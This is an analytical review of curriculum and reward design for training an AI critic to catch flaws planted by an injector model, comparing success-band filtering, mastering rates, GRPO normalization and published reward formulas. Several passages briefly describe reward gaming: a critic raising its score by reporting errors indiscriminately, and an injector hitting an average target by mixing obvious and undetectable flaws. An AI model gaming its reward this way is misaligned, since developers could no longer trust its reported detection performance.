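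They also trained an agent to cross mazes in Minecraft, using five tasks that ranged from a single room to four rooms separated by walls and lava. An agent trained only on the last task made no progress, and one trained on an even mix of the tasks learned slowly. The teacher did about as well as a hand-tuned schedule. But the reported results leave out some unsuccessful runs, so they probably make the method look more reliable than it was.

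In a later Minecraft experiment, *Multi-task curriculum learning in a complex, visual, hard-exploration domain* (2021) trained an agent to obtain 107 items, 24 of which were on the surface. When the curriculum responded only to rising success rates, the agent repeatedly lost the ability to find underground items as it practiced surface ones, and it took roughly 1,000 to 2,000 training updates to recover. A curriculum that also responded to falling success rates prevented this. Goal GAN's store of earlier goals and the older flaws that Juneja and colleagues mix into their critic's training are also meant to prevent forgetting. Both are simpler to set up, but they don't concentrate practice on whatever the learner is forgetting.

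### The mastering-rate criticism

*Mastering Rate based Curriculum Learning* (Willems, Lahlou and Bengio, 2020) describes two ways that a rule that follows progress can still choose tasks badly. At the start, a learner may score zero on every task, so every slope is zero and the rule chooses at random. Much of the training then goes to tasks the learner can't learn yet. Later, its score on an easy task may still be rising slowly while its scores on harder tasks haven't changed, so the easy task keeps getting most of the practice.

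They observed both problems in an agent that trained on three tasks in a grid world. The tasks were to open a locked door, to pick up a box behind a locked door, and to do the same when a ball blocked the door. After the first few thousand steps, the agent hadn't learned to open the door, but 66% of its training was on the other two tasks, the same share they would get from random choice. Around step 500,000, it had learned the first two tasks but still spent 90% of its training on them.

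Willems and colleagues prefer tasks that are "learnable but not learned yet". They define how well the learner has mastered a task as

mastering rate = (recent average − lowest average) ÷ (highest average − lowest average)

where all the averages are of the learner's scores on that task, and the researcher supplies initial estimates of the lowest and highest. The researcher also specifies which tasks should come before which. The learnability of a task is the lowest mastering rate among the tasks that should precede it, or 1 if there are none. The method then weights each task roughly as follows:

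weight = learnability⁶ × (0.6 × (1 − mastering rate) + 0.4 × |slope|) × (1 − mastering rate of the following tasks)

The sixth power nearly excludes a task until the learner has mastered what comes before it. If learnability is 0.5, this factor is below 0.02. The slope, scaled so that the steepest is 1, still contributes in case the estimate of the highest possible score is too low.

The mastering-rate method did much better than the learning-progress method in a series of six tasks in which an agent had to find a key and fetch a ball from a locked room. Ten agents trained with each method. With the learning-progress method, the median agent still scored near zero on the three hardest tasks after 10 million steps. With the mastering-rate method, the agent at the lower quartile scored above 0.8 after 6 million steps.

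Part of this advantage may come from the task ordering, which the learning-progress method didn't have. Willems and colleagues also tried various settings for their own method but used Matiisen and colleagues' settings for the learning-progress method. They also report that their method needed clearly fewer training examples on nine-digit addition, but they used batches of 1,024 examples for the learning-progress methods and 128 or fewer for their own. Smaller batches allow more updates from the same number of examples, so this result is weaker evidence.

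Both problems could affect a critic. If it never catches any flaw in several difficult categories, their slopes are all zero and can't be used to tell which category it is closest to learning. If its detection rate on an easy category is still rising from 0.95 to 0.97, choosing by slope would favor that category over one stuck at zero. A success band from 0.1 to 0.9 would exclude all of these flaws, but the injector would then have to produce others within the band. The mastering rate would be harder to apply because it isn't obvious whether a critic should learn to find swapped variables before wrong comparisons, whereas mazes have a natural order by size.

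The evidence doesn't show that either learning progress or a success band is better. Florensa and colleagues found that the two criteria led to very similar learning in their tests with the four-legged robot. Learning progress required more attempts, because they had to measure performance on each goal before and after an update. *Anticipating the Consequences of Curriculum Decisions with Large Language Models* (2026) still includes both as separate baselines.

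### From goals to flaws

If the generator proposes a goal inside a maze wall, the robot can't reach it, so its success rate is zero and the band excludes it. The band therefore also works as a validity check for goals. It doesn't work as one for flaws, because a critic can report an error where there is none. If the critic wrongly objects to a harmless edit in four of ten attempts, the edit appears to have a detection rate of 0.4, well within the band.

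Goal GAN also relies on nearby goals being similar. Florensa and colleagues assume that a robot trained on enough positions in one area will manage the positions between them, and they add random noise to the generated goals to spread them out. Text has no equivalent measure of distance. Changing one character can turn a planted flaw back into correct code, and two flaws that look almost identical may differ greatly in how hard they are to find. Florensa and colleagues also assume that if a robot can reach a goal at all, some way of acting reaches it reliably. This doesn't hold for a flaw that the critic can only guess at, such as the wrong tax rate.

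Learning progress is harder to measure for flaws than for positions in a maze. A robot that returns to the same position many times practices the skill its developers want. A critic that trains on the same altered function many times may just memorize the answer, and its detection rate will then rise steeply even if it has learned nothing about other functions. Graves and colleagues found the same bias in prediction gain. The slope of the detection rate is therefore meaningful only for a category of flaw, with fresh examples for each measurement.

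These measurements also take many attempts. If each detection rate for wrong comparisons in the table came from ten attempts, each at a different flaw, the standard error of the slope would be about 0.05, as large as the slope. With 100 attempts per measurement, the standard error would be about 0.016, but one category would take 500 critic runs.

Even an accurate slope can mislead, because the flaws in a category change as the injector trains. If the injector learns to plant subtler comparison errors, the critic's detection rate for them would fall even if the critic had forgotten nothing, and a teacher that uses absolute slopes would treat the drop as forgetting. To distinguish forgetting from harder flaws, developers would also have to test the critic on a fixed set of flaws that it never trains on. Matiisen and colleagues avoided this problem by defining their tasks in advance, and they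 left tasks written by a generative model to future work.

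## Why might a critic learn most from flaws it catches half the time?

Detection rates are easier to measure than learning progress, and a mathematical argument supports aiming for a rate near one half. The argument comes from research on reinforcement learning in which each attempt earns 1 for success and 0 for failure. Most of this research trains models on mathematics problems, where the success rate is the share of attempts that reach the right answer. The same formulas apply to a critic that earns 1 for catching a flaw and 0 for missing it, but the best detection rate also depends on how developers train the critic and what they count as a catch.

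### Variance and the gradient

If the critic catches a flaw with probability d, its average reward on that flaw is d. A catch earns 1 − d more than the average, and a miss earns d less. The variance is the average squared distance from the mean:

variance = d(1 − d)² + (1 − d)d² = d(1 − d)

This is zero when the critic always or never catches the flaw, and it peaks at 0.25 when d = 0.5.

To connect variance with learning, we need a model of how training changes d. The simplest has a single parameter, θ, for the critic's skill at finding this flaw, and a logistic curve that turns skill into a probability:

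d = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−θ))

The slope of this curve is also d(1 − d). Since the expected reward is d, this slope is the gradient of the expected reward, which determines how strongly training pushes θ upwards. A small gain in skill therefore raises the detection rate most at d = 0.5. Raising θ by 0.1 increases a detection rate of 0.5 to 0.525, but a rate of 0.1 only to 0.109 and a rate of 0.02 only to 0.022.

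A language model has far more than one parameter. *VICO* (2026), which trains a vision-language model together with the tasks it practices on, gives a more general derivation. For each attempt, there is a change to the model's weights that would make that attempt more likely. If C is the average of these changes over the catches and M is the average over the misses, then

gradient of expected reward = d(1 − d) × (C − M)

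C − M always equals 1 in the one-parameter model, but in a language model it varies from flaw to flaw. *VICO* assumes that limits on the size of each update keep C − M within a fixed range, and concludes that the learning signal is proportional to d(1 − d). That doesn't quite follow, because C − M can still vary a lot within that range. If C − M is twice as large for a flaw with d = 0.2 as for one with d = 0.5, the harder flaw gives the larger gradient.

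Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, more carefully prove only an upper limit on the gradient, because the second factor depends on the question and the model. *Prompt replay* (2026) likewise derives an upper limit on how much one update can improve the model. These limits show that flaws with detection rates near 0 or 1 can't teach the critic much in this way, but they don't show that flaws at one half teach it the most.

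The exact peak also depends on the logistic curve. Suppose that to catch the flaw in the search function, the critic has to notice that the loop stops early and then work out that this skips a position. If each step's success probability follows the logistic curve with the same θ, the gradient peaks at a detection rate of 0.44. With many such steps, the peak approaches 0.37.

### Groups with both catches and misses

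A second argument for one half doesn't need any model of skill. Under GRPO, the critic learns from a flaw only if a group of attempts contains both catches and misses. With G attempts, the chance that all of them are catches is d^G and the chance that all are misses is (1 − d)^G. The chance of a mixed group is therefore

1 − d^G − (1 − d)^G

The chance that a critic's attempts include both a catch and a miss also peaks at d = 0.5. With eight attempts, it is 0.99 at d = 0.5, 0.57 at d = 0.1 and 0.15 at d = 0.02.

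But the curve is nearly flat in the middle. At d = 0.3, a group of eight is still mixed 94% of the time. Larger groups flatten it further. With 64 attempts, as in *DeepSeekMath*, a flaw with d = 0.02 gives a mixed group 73% of the time. This argument rules out flaws with very high or very low detection rates, but gives little reason to prefer 0.5 to 0.3.

### The effect of normalization

GRPO's advantage formula also divides by the group's standard deviation, which is about √(d(1 − d)) in a large group. Dividing d(1 − d) by its own square root leaves the square root, so the gradient becomes

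√(d(1 − d)) × (C − M)

Dividing the advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards gives more weight to rare results. At a catch rate of d = 0.5, it doubles the advantage of a catch from 0.5 to 1. At d = 0.1, it raises the advantage from 0.9 to 3. The learning signal is still largest at d = 0.5, but it falls more slowly on either side.

Normalization can't help when a group contains no catches, though, which is common in small groups. The table compares the versions. The first row gives actual probabilities, and the other rows give each quantity as a share of its value at d = 0.5, assuming C − M is the same for every flaw.

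| | d = 0.02 | d = 0.1 | d = 0.3 | d = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mixed group of eight | 15% | 57% | 94% | 99% |
| Gradient without normalization | 8% | 36% | 84% | 100% |
| Gradient with normalization, very large groups | 28% | 60% | 92% | 100% |
| Gradient with normalization, groups of eight | 11% | 45% | 89% | 100% |
| Gain in d from one normalized update, very large groups | 2% | 22% | 77% | 100% |

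The last row follows a formula in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which finds that one GRPO update changes the success rate in proportion to [d(1 − d)]^(3/2). The one-parameter model gives the same result because the update moves θ in proportion to √(d(1 − d)), and multiplying that by the logistic curve's slope, d(1 − d), gives the gain in d. So although normalization flattens the gradient, the gain in d still falls steeply for hard flaws.

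These calculations cover only one update, so they may undervalue hard flaws. Raising a detection rate from 0.02 to 0.1 adds just 0.08, but it makes a mixed group of eight almost four times as likely, so the critic can learn much more from later updates. The calculations also measure improvement on the flaw the critic just practiced on, whereas developers want it to find other flaws.

Some developers leave out the division. In *SPICE*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) train one model both to write questions from documents and to answer them without seeing the documents. They subtract the average reward but don't divide by the standard deviation, because they want updates to reflect a learning signal instead of noise caused by a question's difficulty. The d(1 − d) curve is the relevant one for a system like theirs.

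### Filtering mathematics problems by success rate

In *Online Difficulty Filtering for Reasoning Oriented Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hong and colleagues (2025) tested the idea on models that solve mathematics problems. During training, they sampled 16 answers to each problem and kept only the problems whose success rates fell within a chosen range, continuing until they had a full batch. They compared average scores on five benchmarks for a model with 3 billion parameters.

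| Success rates kept | Average score |
|---|---|
| All problems | 26.3 |
| Above 0 and below 1 | 27.3 |
| 0.1 to 0.9 | 28.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.8 | 29.8 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 30.1 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 29.9 |

Narrowing the band improved scores until it reached about 0.3 to 0.7, and narrowing it more brought no further gain. Removing only hard problems or only easy ones gave scores between 23.8 and 25.9, lower than training on all the problems did. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 41.8 with the 0.3 to 0.7 band and 39.6 without filtering.

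Small differences in the table don't mean much. On AIME, one of the five benchmarks, each problem is worth 3.3 points, so one more correct answer raises the average by almost 0.7. The poor results for one-sided filters are also hard to explain by variance alone, since removing only the problems the model always fails should hurt it very little. The overall pattern still supports using problems of intermediate difficulty. But since all the bands are centered on one half, the experiment can't show whether a band centered on 0.3 would work better.

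Training with the narrowest band needed fewer than half as many updates to pass the best result of unfiltered training, but the model had to attempt many more problems to fill each batch, which could make the whole run longer. An injector that reliably planted flaws in the right range would avoid these extra attempts, although training the injector also takes compute.

Bae and colleagues also try to link variance to learning with a proof about how far the starting model is from the best model it could become, given a penalty for moving away from its starting behavior. They state that this distance is at least the variance divided by twice the square of the penalty's strength, but this isn't always true. With a success rate of 0.5 and a penalty strength of 1, the distance is 0.120, while their minimum is 0.125. Their exact formula for the distance peaks at a success rate of about 0.42 for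 this penalty, and at about 0.10 when the penalty is ten times weaker. Peaks below 0.5 make sense because a model has more room to improve on problems it usually fails. The distance is a poor guide to how much the model learns from one update, so the benchmark scores are better evidence for the filter than the proof.

Mahrooghi and colleagues chose problems before the model attempted them. They trained a small second network to predict the standard deviation of the rewards on each problem, and usually picked the problem with the highest prediction. On a collection of more than 3 million mathematics problems, all five models they trained were 2.7 to 4.3 percentage points more accurate than with ordinary GRPO. Each method had eight processors, and theirs used one of them for the second network.

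The same study also tested an earlier method, Prompt Curriculum Learning, which predicts each problem's success rate and picks problems near a target rate. It did worse than ordinary GRPO for four of the five models. Prompt Curriculum Learning and the study's own method both look for problems of intermediate difficulty, so how a developer finds them may matter as much as the target.

### Training on the label

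All of this assumes that the critic learns from rewards for its own attempts. But the developer knows that a planted flaw is a flaw, and can train the critic on that label directly. Supervised training of this kind usually maximizes log d, the logarithm of the probability that the critic gives the right verdict. The gradient of log d is the gradient of d divided by d, so for the one-parameter critic it is

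d(1 − d) ÷ d = 1 − d

This is highest for flaws that the critic never catches.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training on labels with basic reinforcement learning on an image classification task with 1,000 possible labels. An untrained classifier is right about once in a thousand tries. Training on the labels steadily improved it. Basic reinforcement learning made little progress, even with many guesses per image, because it rewarded only correct guesses and these were so rare.

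Label training is simple when the critic gives only a verdict. If the critic writes out its reasoning first, the probability of the right verdict depends on every line of reasoning it might write, and there are too many to add up. The developer can either supply a written explanation, as McAleese and colleagues' contractors did, or go back to sampling.

*Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* also proposes a compromise for the second case. It divides by the group's average reward instead of the standard deviation, giving more weight to problems that the model rarely solves. The model still learns nothing from a group with no successes. For the one-parameter critic, the gradient under this rule peaks at d = 0.26 with eight attempts and at d = 0.17 with sixteen. The rule matched or beat GRPO on four mathematics benchmarks with two models. A developer who trained the critic this way should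 probably also lower the injector's target detection rate. Wei and colleagues' reward for planting bugs already peaks at a low but nonzero solve rate.

But some of the flaws that a critic never catches are impossible to find, like the wrong tax rate in the payroll program, or aren't flaws at all. Label training would still push the critic hard to report them, and the critic could respond by memorizing the examples or by reporting more errors everywhere. So although label training can use harder flaws, it relies more on the validity check.

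### Why another calculation gives 85%

Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019) concluded in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning* that a learner improves fastest at sorting examples into two categories when its accuracy is about 85%, which is much higher than one half.

In their model, each example provides evidence of strength Δ for the correct category. The learner perceives this evidence with random noise, which follows a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution), and chooses the category that the noisy evidence favors. Its skill is its precision, β, which is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. Training reduces the noise and changes nothing else. The learner's accuracy is

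accuracy = F(βΔ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of accuracy with respect to β is Δ × f(βΔ), where f is the height of the bell curve. If Δ is close to zero, the example is so ambiguous that a little more precision hardly helps. If Δ is very large, the learner is already nearly always right. The slope is greatest when βΔ = 1, which gives an accuracy of 84.1%.

The two calculations differ mainly in how skill affects performance. In the first, training adds to θ, so it makes every flaw easier to catch, including one that the critic catches half the time. In the second, training multiplies the evidence, and an example with 50% accuracy provides no evidence to multiply. The shape of the curve matters much less. If we keep the logistic curve but set θ = βΔ and let training raise β, the accuracy at which the critic learns most moves from 50% to about 82%.

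A critic probably improves in both ways. If it learns to test search functions on a one-item list, it can start catching flaws it used to miss, which is more like adding to θ. If it already compares each formula with the previous one but often misreads a sign, practice would make an existing judgment more precise.

The model also treats the two categories symmetrically, so the learner never does worse than chance, but a critic that rarely reports errors can miss a subtle flaw 90% of the time. For a critic that is equally accurate on flawed and flawless work, 85% accuracy means a detection rate of 0.85 and a false-alarm rate of 0.15. The model's learner is told the correct category after each example, so it can learn without first getting one right.

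Wilson and colleagues tested the rule in three simulations. In one, they trained a small neural network to decide whether handwritten digits were odd or even, or whether they were below five. They held its training error rate at levels from 5% to 30%, in 5-point steps, and repeated each run 1,000 times. Accuracy on new digits was highest at or near a 15% error rate, where it was about 10 points higher than at the worst level. The rule also held for a single-layer network and for a model of how monkeys learn to judge the direction of moving dots.

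The optimal accuracy depends on the noise, and two other noise distributions in the paper give 82% and 75%. The peak is also broad. By the paper's formula, a learner held at 70% accuracy eventually reaches about 87% of the precision it would have reached at the optimum in the same time, and one held at 95% reaches about 84%.

Adapting the difficulty matters much more than choosing between a 50% and an 85% target. If examples get harder as the learner improves, enough to keep its accuracy constant, its precision grows with the square root of training time. If the difficulty stays fixed, precision grows no faster than the square root of the logarithm of time. This supports retraining the injector each round with either target.

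Wilson and colleagues don't claim that the rule covers every learner. An ideal Bayesian learner with perfect memory would draw the same conclusions from a set of examples regardless of their order. They also expect that learners that improve quickly within a large batch might benefit from some harder examples. Current language models train on batches of sampled attempts, so the 85% target doesn't automatically apply to them either.

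### Catching half the flaws by guessing

A detection rate of one half can also come from guessing. Suppose two critics each examine 100 flawed functions and 100 flawless ones, and report only whether each one contains an error. Both catch 50 of the flaws, so d = 0.5. The first raises 5 false alarms, a false-alarm rate of 0.05, so 91% of its error reports are correct. The second raises 50 false alarms, so only half of its error reports are correct, the same as expected from random guessing.

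If the injector's reward depends only on d, it gets the same reward from both critics. The variance is 0.25 in both cases, and 99% of groups of eight contain both catches and misses. But the second critic's catches are unrelated to the flaws. Reinforcing them only makes the critic more likely to report errors, while training on flawless functions makes it less likely to. When the critic reports errors at a rate of 0.5 for both kinds of function, these effects cancel out.

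Even the first critic could improve its score without getting better at telling flawed functions from flawless ones. It misses flaws much more often than it raises false alarms, so it would gain by reporting flaws more readily. Under the same Gaussian assumptions as the 85% calculation, its overall accuracy would rise from 72.5% to a maximum of 79.5% if it caught 79% of the flaws and raised false alarms on 21% of the flawless functions.

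Developers can reduce this problem by requiring the critic to identify the flaw. In a ten-line function with one faulty line, a critic that always reports an error and picks a line at random is right 10% of the time, so a detection rate of 0.5 would be well above chance. But another model may have to judge whether the critic found the right flaw, and that model will make mistakes. *Rate or Fate?* finds that if such a check is more likely to accept wrong answers than to reject right ones, or the reverse, the best success rate moves away from one half but stays intermediate.

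When the injector edits existing work, developers can also run the critic on the original. If the critic objects to both the altered function and the original in five of ten attempts, nothing suggests that it noticed the edit. If it objects to the original only once, it probably noticed. Checking the original doubles the number of critic runs, and it isn't possible when the injector writes a flawed answer from scratch.

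### Averages over many flaws

The argument for one half applies to each flaw separately, and an average over many flaws can hide how much their rates vary. If a critic always catches 50 of 100 flaws and never catches the other 50, its average detection rate is one half, but d(1 − d) is zero for every flaw and no group contains both catches and misses. If it catches each flaw half the time, the average is the same, but nearly every group of eight gives a learning signal.

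If m is the average detection rate, then

average of d(1 − d) = m(1 − m) − variance of d across the flaws

In the first case, m(1 − m) and the variance across flaws are both 0.25, so their difference is 0. If half the flaws have a detection rate of 0.3 and the other half 0.7, the variance across flaws is 0.04, which leaves 0.21, or 84% of the maximum. For a given average detection rate, the critic learns less when the rates differ more across flaws.

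In experiments on mathematics problems, *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* found that training with GRPO moved the success rates of individual problems towards 0 and 1. A critic that trains repeatedly on the same flaws may likewise end up catching some almost always and others almost never, leaving few to learn from even if its average catch rate is moderate.

An injector rewarded for an average catch rate of one half could reach that target by mixing obvious flaws with undetectable ones. Liu and colleagues avoid this by rewarding their question writer for each question separately, with the highest reward when the answering model succeeds half the time. However, they report the question writer's progress using averages. They tested versions from later in training against a fixed earlier version of the answering model, using questions based on 128 documents, and the average success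 rate fell from 55% to 35%. The questions got harder on average, but this could be because each became a little harder or because the model never answered a growing share of them correctly.

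## Which reward formulas favour partial detection, and where do they peak?

Even when developers reward each flaw separately, the formula they choose determines which detection rate earns the most. Several groups have published formulas that reward partial success most, but only Yang and colleagues designed theirs for a model that detects errors. The others train one model to write questions for a second model to answer, or to plant bugs for it to repair.

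Let x be the share of K attempts that succeed, where success means catching a flaw, answering a question or repairing a bug. All the formulas use x to estimate the true success rate d.

### Formulas that peak at one half

The simplest formula has the shape of a tent. It rises in a straight line from 0 to 1 at x = 0.5 and then falls back to 0:

reward = 1 − 2|x − 1/2|

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu et al., 2025) uses this shape to train a model that writes mathematics questions for a solver. There are no correct answers to check against, so the solver attempts each question ten times and its most common answer is treated as correct. Here x is the share of attempts that give this answer, which can be very different from accuracy. Suppose five attempts give the same wrong answer, one gives the right answer, and the other four each give a different wrong answer. The agreement is 0.5, so the question earns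 the full reward, although the solver was right only once.

For a critic that reports only whether there is an error, agreement and accuracy give the same reward. With only two possible verdicts, the more common one has a share of either x or 1 − x, and the tent has the same value at both. A developer could therefore compute the reward from agreement without knowing whether the work was flawed, but a harmless edit that splits the critic's verdicts would then earn as much as a real flaw. If the critic also has to locate the flaw, agreement becomes misleading again, because half the attempts could point to the same wrong line.

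Huang and colleagues also penalise repetition. They group the questions in each batch by similarity of wording and subtract each group's share of the batch from the reward of every question in it. If a quarter of the questions are near-copies, each earns at most 0.75. An unusual question with x = 0.4 earns almost 0.8, so variety can outweigh a small difference in difficulty.

In *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision*, Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025) keep the tent-shaped reward and the repetition penalty, but show the question writer up to five human-labeled examples. They also describe a term that measures how close a question is to those examples, but their printed formula omits it.

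Liu and colleagues base their reward on the variance of the attempts, x(1 − x), which is at most 0.25:

reward = exp(−(x(1 − x) − 0.25)² ÷ 0.02)

This reward equals 1 at x = 0.5 and about 0.04 when every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails. They argue that the curve gives "better gradient signals near the optimum" than the tent, but the formula suggests the opposite. The variance changes little near one half, and squaring its distance from 0.25 flattens the curve further. A question with x = 0.4 gets a reward of 0.995, compared with 0.8 under the tent, so the question writer has almost no incentive to move from 0.4 to 0.5. The reward falls steeply only farther out, from 0.92 at x = 0.3 to 0.28 at x = 0.1.

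They compared this reward with three others, and it did best in their tests on question answering. One of the others, a flat band, gives 1 for any mixture of successes and failures and 0 otherwise.

Other groups use a narrower band to filter the solver's training data. Huang and colleagues keep a question only if three to seven of the ten attempts agree with the most common answer. Yu and colleagues use limits of 0.3 and 0.7, but they describe these as quantiles in the text and apply them to success rates in the formula. The two readings can give very different results. If most questions are extremely hard, the middle 40% could all have success rates near zero.

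### Formulas that fall as success rises

Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Absolute Zero*, train one model both to write small programming puzzles and to solve them. The solver has to predict a program's output, find an input that gives a particular output, or write a program that fits a set of examples. Python runs the programs, so the correct results are known. The puzzle writer's reward is

reward = 1 − x if 0 < x < 1, and 0 if x = 0 or x = 1

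The exception at x = 0 makes this an intermediate-detection reward. Without it, the formula would match the reward that Juneja and colleagues give for real flaws, which is highest when the critic never catches the flaw. The exception at x = 1 has no effect, because 1 − 1 is already 0.

Yang and colleagues adapted this formula for detection and use it unchanged for flaws that pass the validity check.

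Wei and colleagues adapted it for bug repair and added a penalty, α, which they set to 0.8:

reward = 1 − (1 + α)x if 0 < x < 1, and −α if x = 0 or x = 1

This is Zhao and colleagues' reward multiplied by 1 + α and then lowered by α. Wei and colleagues say α only shifts the reward, but α also scales it.

Unless a bug defeats every repair attempt, the rewards of the injector and the repairing model are almost zero-sum. The repairing model earns +1 for each fix and −1 for each failure, which averages 2x − 1, where x is the fraction of attempts that succeed. The injector earns 1 − 1.8x, so the two rewards add up to just 0.2x.

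### Rewards for invalid work

The value of α also affects how strongly the injector learns to produce valid bugs. An invalid bug earns −1. With α = 0.8, a valid bug that the model never fixes earns −0.8, only 0.2 more than an invalid one, while a bug it fixes in one of eight attempts earns 0.775. With α = 0.2, the never-fixed bug would earn −0.2, which is 0.8 more than an invalid one. A high α therefore gives the injector a strong reason to avoid bugs that the model always or never fixes, but less reason to prefer a valid bug of this kind to an invalid one.

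The other systems differ in how they score invalid or badly formatted questions. Zhao and colleagues give −1 to a puzzle that fails their checks and 0 to a valid one that the solver always or never solves. Liu and colleagues give −0.1 to an invalid question, not far below the 0.04 for a valid question at either extreme. Huang and colleagues give 0 to a badly formatted question, the same as for a question on which all ten attempts agree.

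Under Yang and colleagues' rule, an answer earns 0 if it fails the validity check or if it contains a real flaw that the critic always catches. If a group contains only these two kinds of answer, the injector learns nothing about which is better. Yang and colleagues reserve −1 for refusals and other trivial answers, which can pass the check without containing a useful flaw.

### The formulas compared over ten attempts

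Wei and colleagues also analyze a more general family of rewards:

reward = x^a × (1 − x)^b

The reward peaks at x = a ÷ (a + b), so a developer can place the peak anywhere between 0 and 1. If a and b are both 1, the reward is the variance. If a = 1 and b = 4, the reward peaks at 0.2.

The table shows the reward each formula gives for different numbers of successes in ten attempts. To make the formulas comparable, x is the success rate in all of them, including the tent. The last row is x(1 − x)⁴ scaled so that its highest value is 1.

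| Formula | Designed for | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent (Huang and colleagues) | Answering questions | 0 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Variance reward (Liu and colleagues) | Answering questions | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.92 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.04 |
| Flat band | Answering questions | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 − x, with 0 at x = 0 (Zhao and colleagues) | Solving code puzzles | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
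| 1 − x, with 0 at x = 0 (Yang and colleagues) | Detecting errors | 0 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |
| 1 − 1.8x, with −0.8 at both ends (Wei and colleagues) | Repairing bugs | −0.80 | 0.82 | 0.46 | 0.10 | −0.44 | −0.80 |
| x(1 − x)⁴, rescaled | General analysis | 0 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.38 | 0.02 | 0 |

The formulas differ most on flaws that the critic rarely catches. Compared with a flaw caught in five of ten attempts, a flaw caught in only one earns much less under the tent, the same under the flat band, and almost twice as much under Yang and colleagues' rule.

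### How the number of attempts sets the target

In the table, the reward for Yang and colleagues' injector is highest at exactly one catch in ten attempts, but the injector can't control the result of each attempt. A flaw with a true rate of 0.1 goes uncaught in all ten attempts about 35% of the time, and the reward is then zero. The target rate is the true rate d with the highest average reward, which can differ from the x with the highest reward.

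For Yang and colleagues' formula, the calculation is short. If the reward were always 1 − x, its average would be 1 − d. But with probability (1 − d)^K, the critic misses the flaw every time, and the injector gets 0 instead of 1. Subtracting this loss gives

average reward = 1 − d − (1 − d)^K

To find the peak, set the derivative with respect to d to zero:

−1 + K(1 − d)^(K−1) = 0

target rate = 1 − K^(−1/(K−1))

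With the ten attempts that Yang and colleagues use, the target rate is 0.23. A flaw at this rate earns 0.70 on average, compared with 0.55 at d = 0.1 and 0.50 at d = 0.5.

Wei and colleagues make the same kind of calculation for bug repair. In general, if k of the K attempts succeed, the average reward is the sum over all possible k of

(probability of k successes) × (reward at x = k ÷ K)

They point out that a small group of attempts can't distinguish a very low solve rate from zero, so the injector has to leave some margin. They put the best solve rate "around 0.2", based on a plot for eight attempts. The exact peak is 0.26, but the average reward is only slightly lower at 0.2 (0.34, compared with 0.37 at the peak). α doesn't affect the target, because multiplying every reward by the same positive number and subtracting a constant doesn't move the peak.

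The tent, the variance reward and the flat band each give the same reward at x and 1 − x, and that reward never falls as x moves towards one half. Their average rewards therefore peak at d = 0.5 for any number of attempts above one. For the flat band, the average reward is the chance that a group contains both successes and failures.

| Formula | K = 4 | K = 8 | K = 10 | K = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
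| Tent, variance reward and flat band | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 − x with 0 at x = 0, and Wei and colleagues' version for any α | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.05 |
| x(1 − x)⁴ | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |

With more attempts, the target in the last row approaches a ÷ (a + b) = 0.2, as Wei and colleagues predict. With few attempts, it is somewhat closer to one half.

The peak in the middle row approaches zero as the number of attempts, K, increases. With two attempts, the average reward is d(1 − d), which peaks at one half. The peak falls to 0.23 with 10 attempts and 0.05 with 100. With enough attempts, the critic will catch almost any flaw it can catch at all at least once, so the exception at x = 0 rarely applies and the reward becomes practically zero-sum. A developer who increased K to measure detection rates more accurately would therefore also lower the injector's target, even with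 the same formula.

### Descriptions that don't match the targets

The descriptions of several of these rewards suggest a higher target than the formulas produce. Zhao and colleagues call theirs a "learnability reward" and write that it is highest for "tasks of moderate difficulty". Liu and colleagues report that *Absolute Zero* uses eight attempts to estimate learnability, which puts its target at 0.26. Yang and colleagues describe their target as "hard-but-solvable" flaws, which is closer to the calculated rate of 0.23. Wei and colleagues are the most precise, saying that the reward is highest at low but nonzero solve rates.

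Yu and colleagues compare several of these formulas in one notation and note that Zhao and colleagues' reward peaks near zero success. It does peak there as a function of the observed share x, but not as a function of the true success rate when K is small.

The peak is also fairly broad. With ten attempts, a flaw with a true detection rate anywhere from 0.13 to 0.36 earns at least 90% of the highest average reward under Yang and colleagues' formula. But the reward still favors difficult flaws over those the critic catches half the time, since any flaw with a true detection rate between about 0.08 and 0.5 earns more on average.

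Averaging over attempts makes some other differences between formulas matter less. At x = 0.3, the tent gives 60% of its maximum and the variance reward gives 92%, but for a flaw with a true rate of 0.3 and ten attempts, the average rewards are 76% and 84% of their peaks. The flat band's average reward changes smoothly with the true rate, as it does for all these formulas, although Liu and colleagues also argue that the band's sudden jumps could destabilize training. Individual rewards can still jump when one more attempt succeeds, which adds noise.

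### When a target below one half makes sense

A target of 0.23 or 0.26 may be reasonable. At the peak of Yang and colleagues' formula, the chance that all K attempts miss the flaw is (1 − d) ÷ K. For K = 8, this is about 9%, so about 91% of groups of eight include at least one catch. If the critic trains in groups of the same size, it will rarely waste a group on a flaw at the target rate.

The problem is worse when the two numbers differ. If a developer measures each flaw with 100 attempts but trains the critic in groups of eight, the injector's target is 0.05, and only about 31% of the groups contain a catch.

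The best formula also depends on how the critic learns. Under the rule from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning*, which divides by the group's average reward, a catch has an advantage of (1 − x) ÷ x, and a miss has an advantage of −1. For the one-parameter critic, making a catch more likely pushes θ up in proportion to 1 − d, and making a miss less likely pushes it up in proportion to d. Averaged over the group, the update is

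(1 − x)(1 − d) + (1 − x)d = 1 − x

If the group contains no catches, the update is zero. Yang and colleagues' reward equals the size of the update, so their injector would earn the most for flaws that produce the largest updates in this simple critic.

But Yang and colleagues train their critic with GRPO, which updates this simple critic most when it detects a flaw half the time. By this measure, their reward favors flaws that are somewhat too hard for a critic trained this way. The calculation assumes a very simple critic, though, so it is a weak reason to reject their formula.

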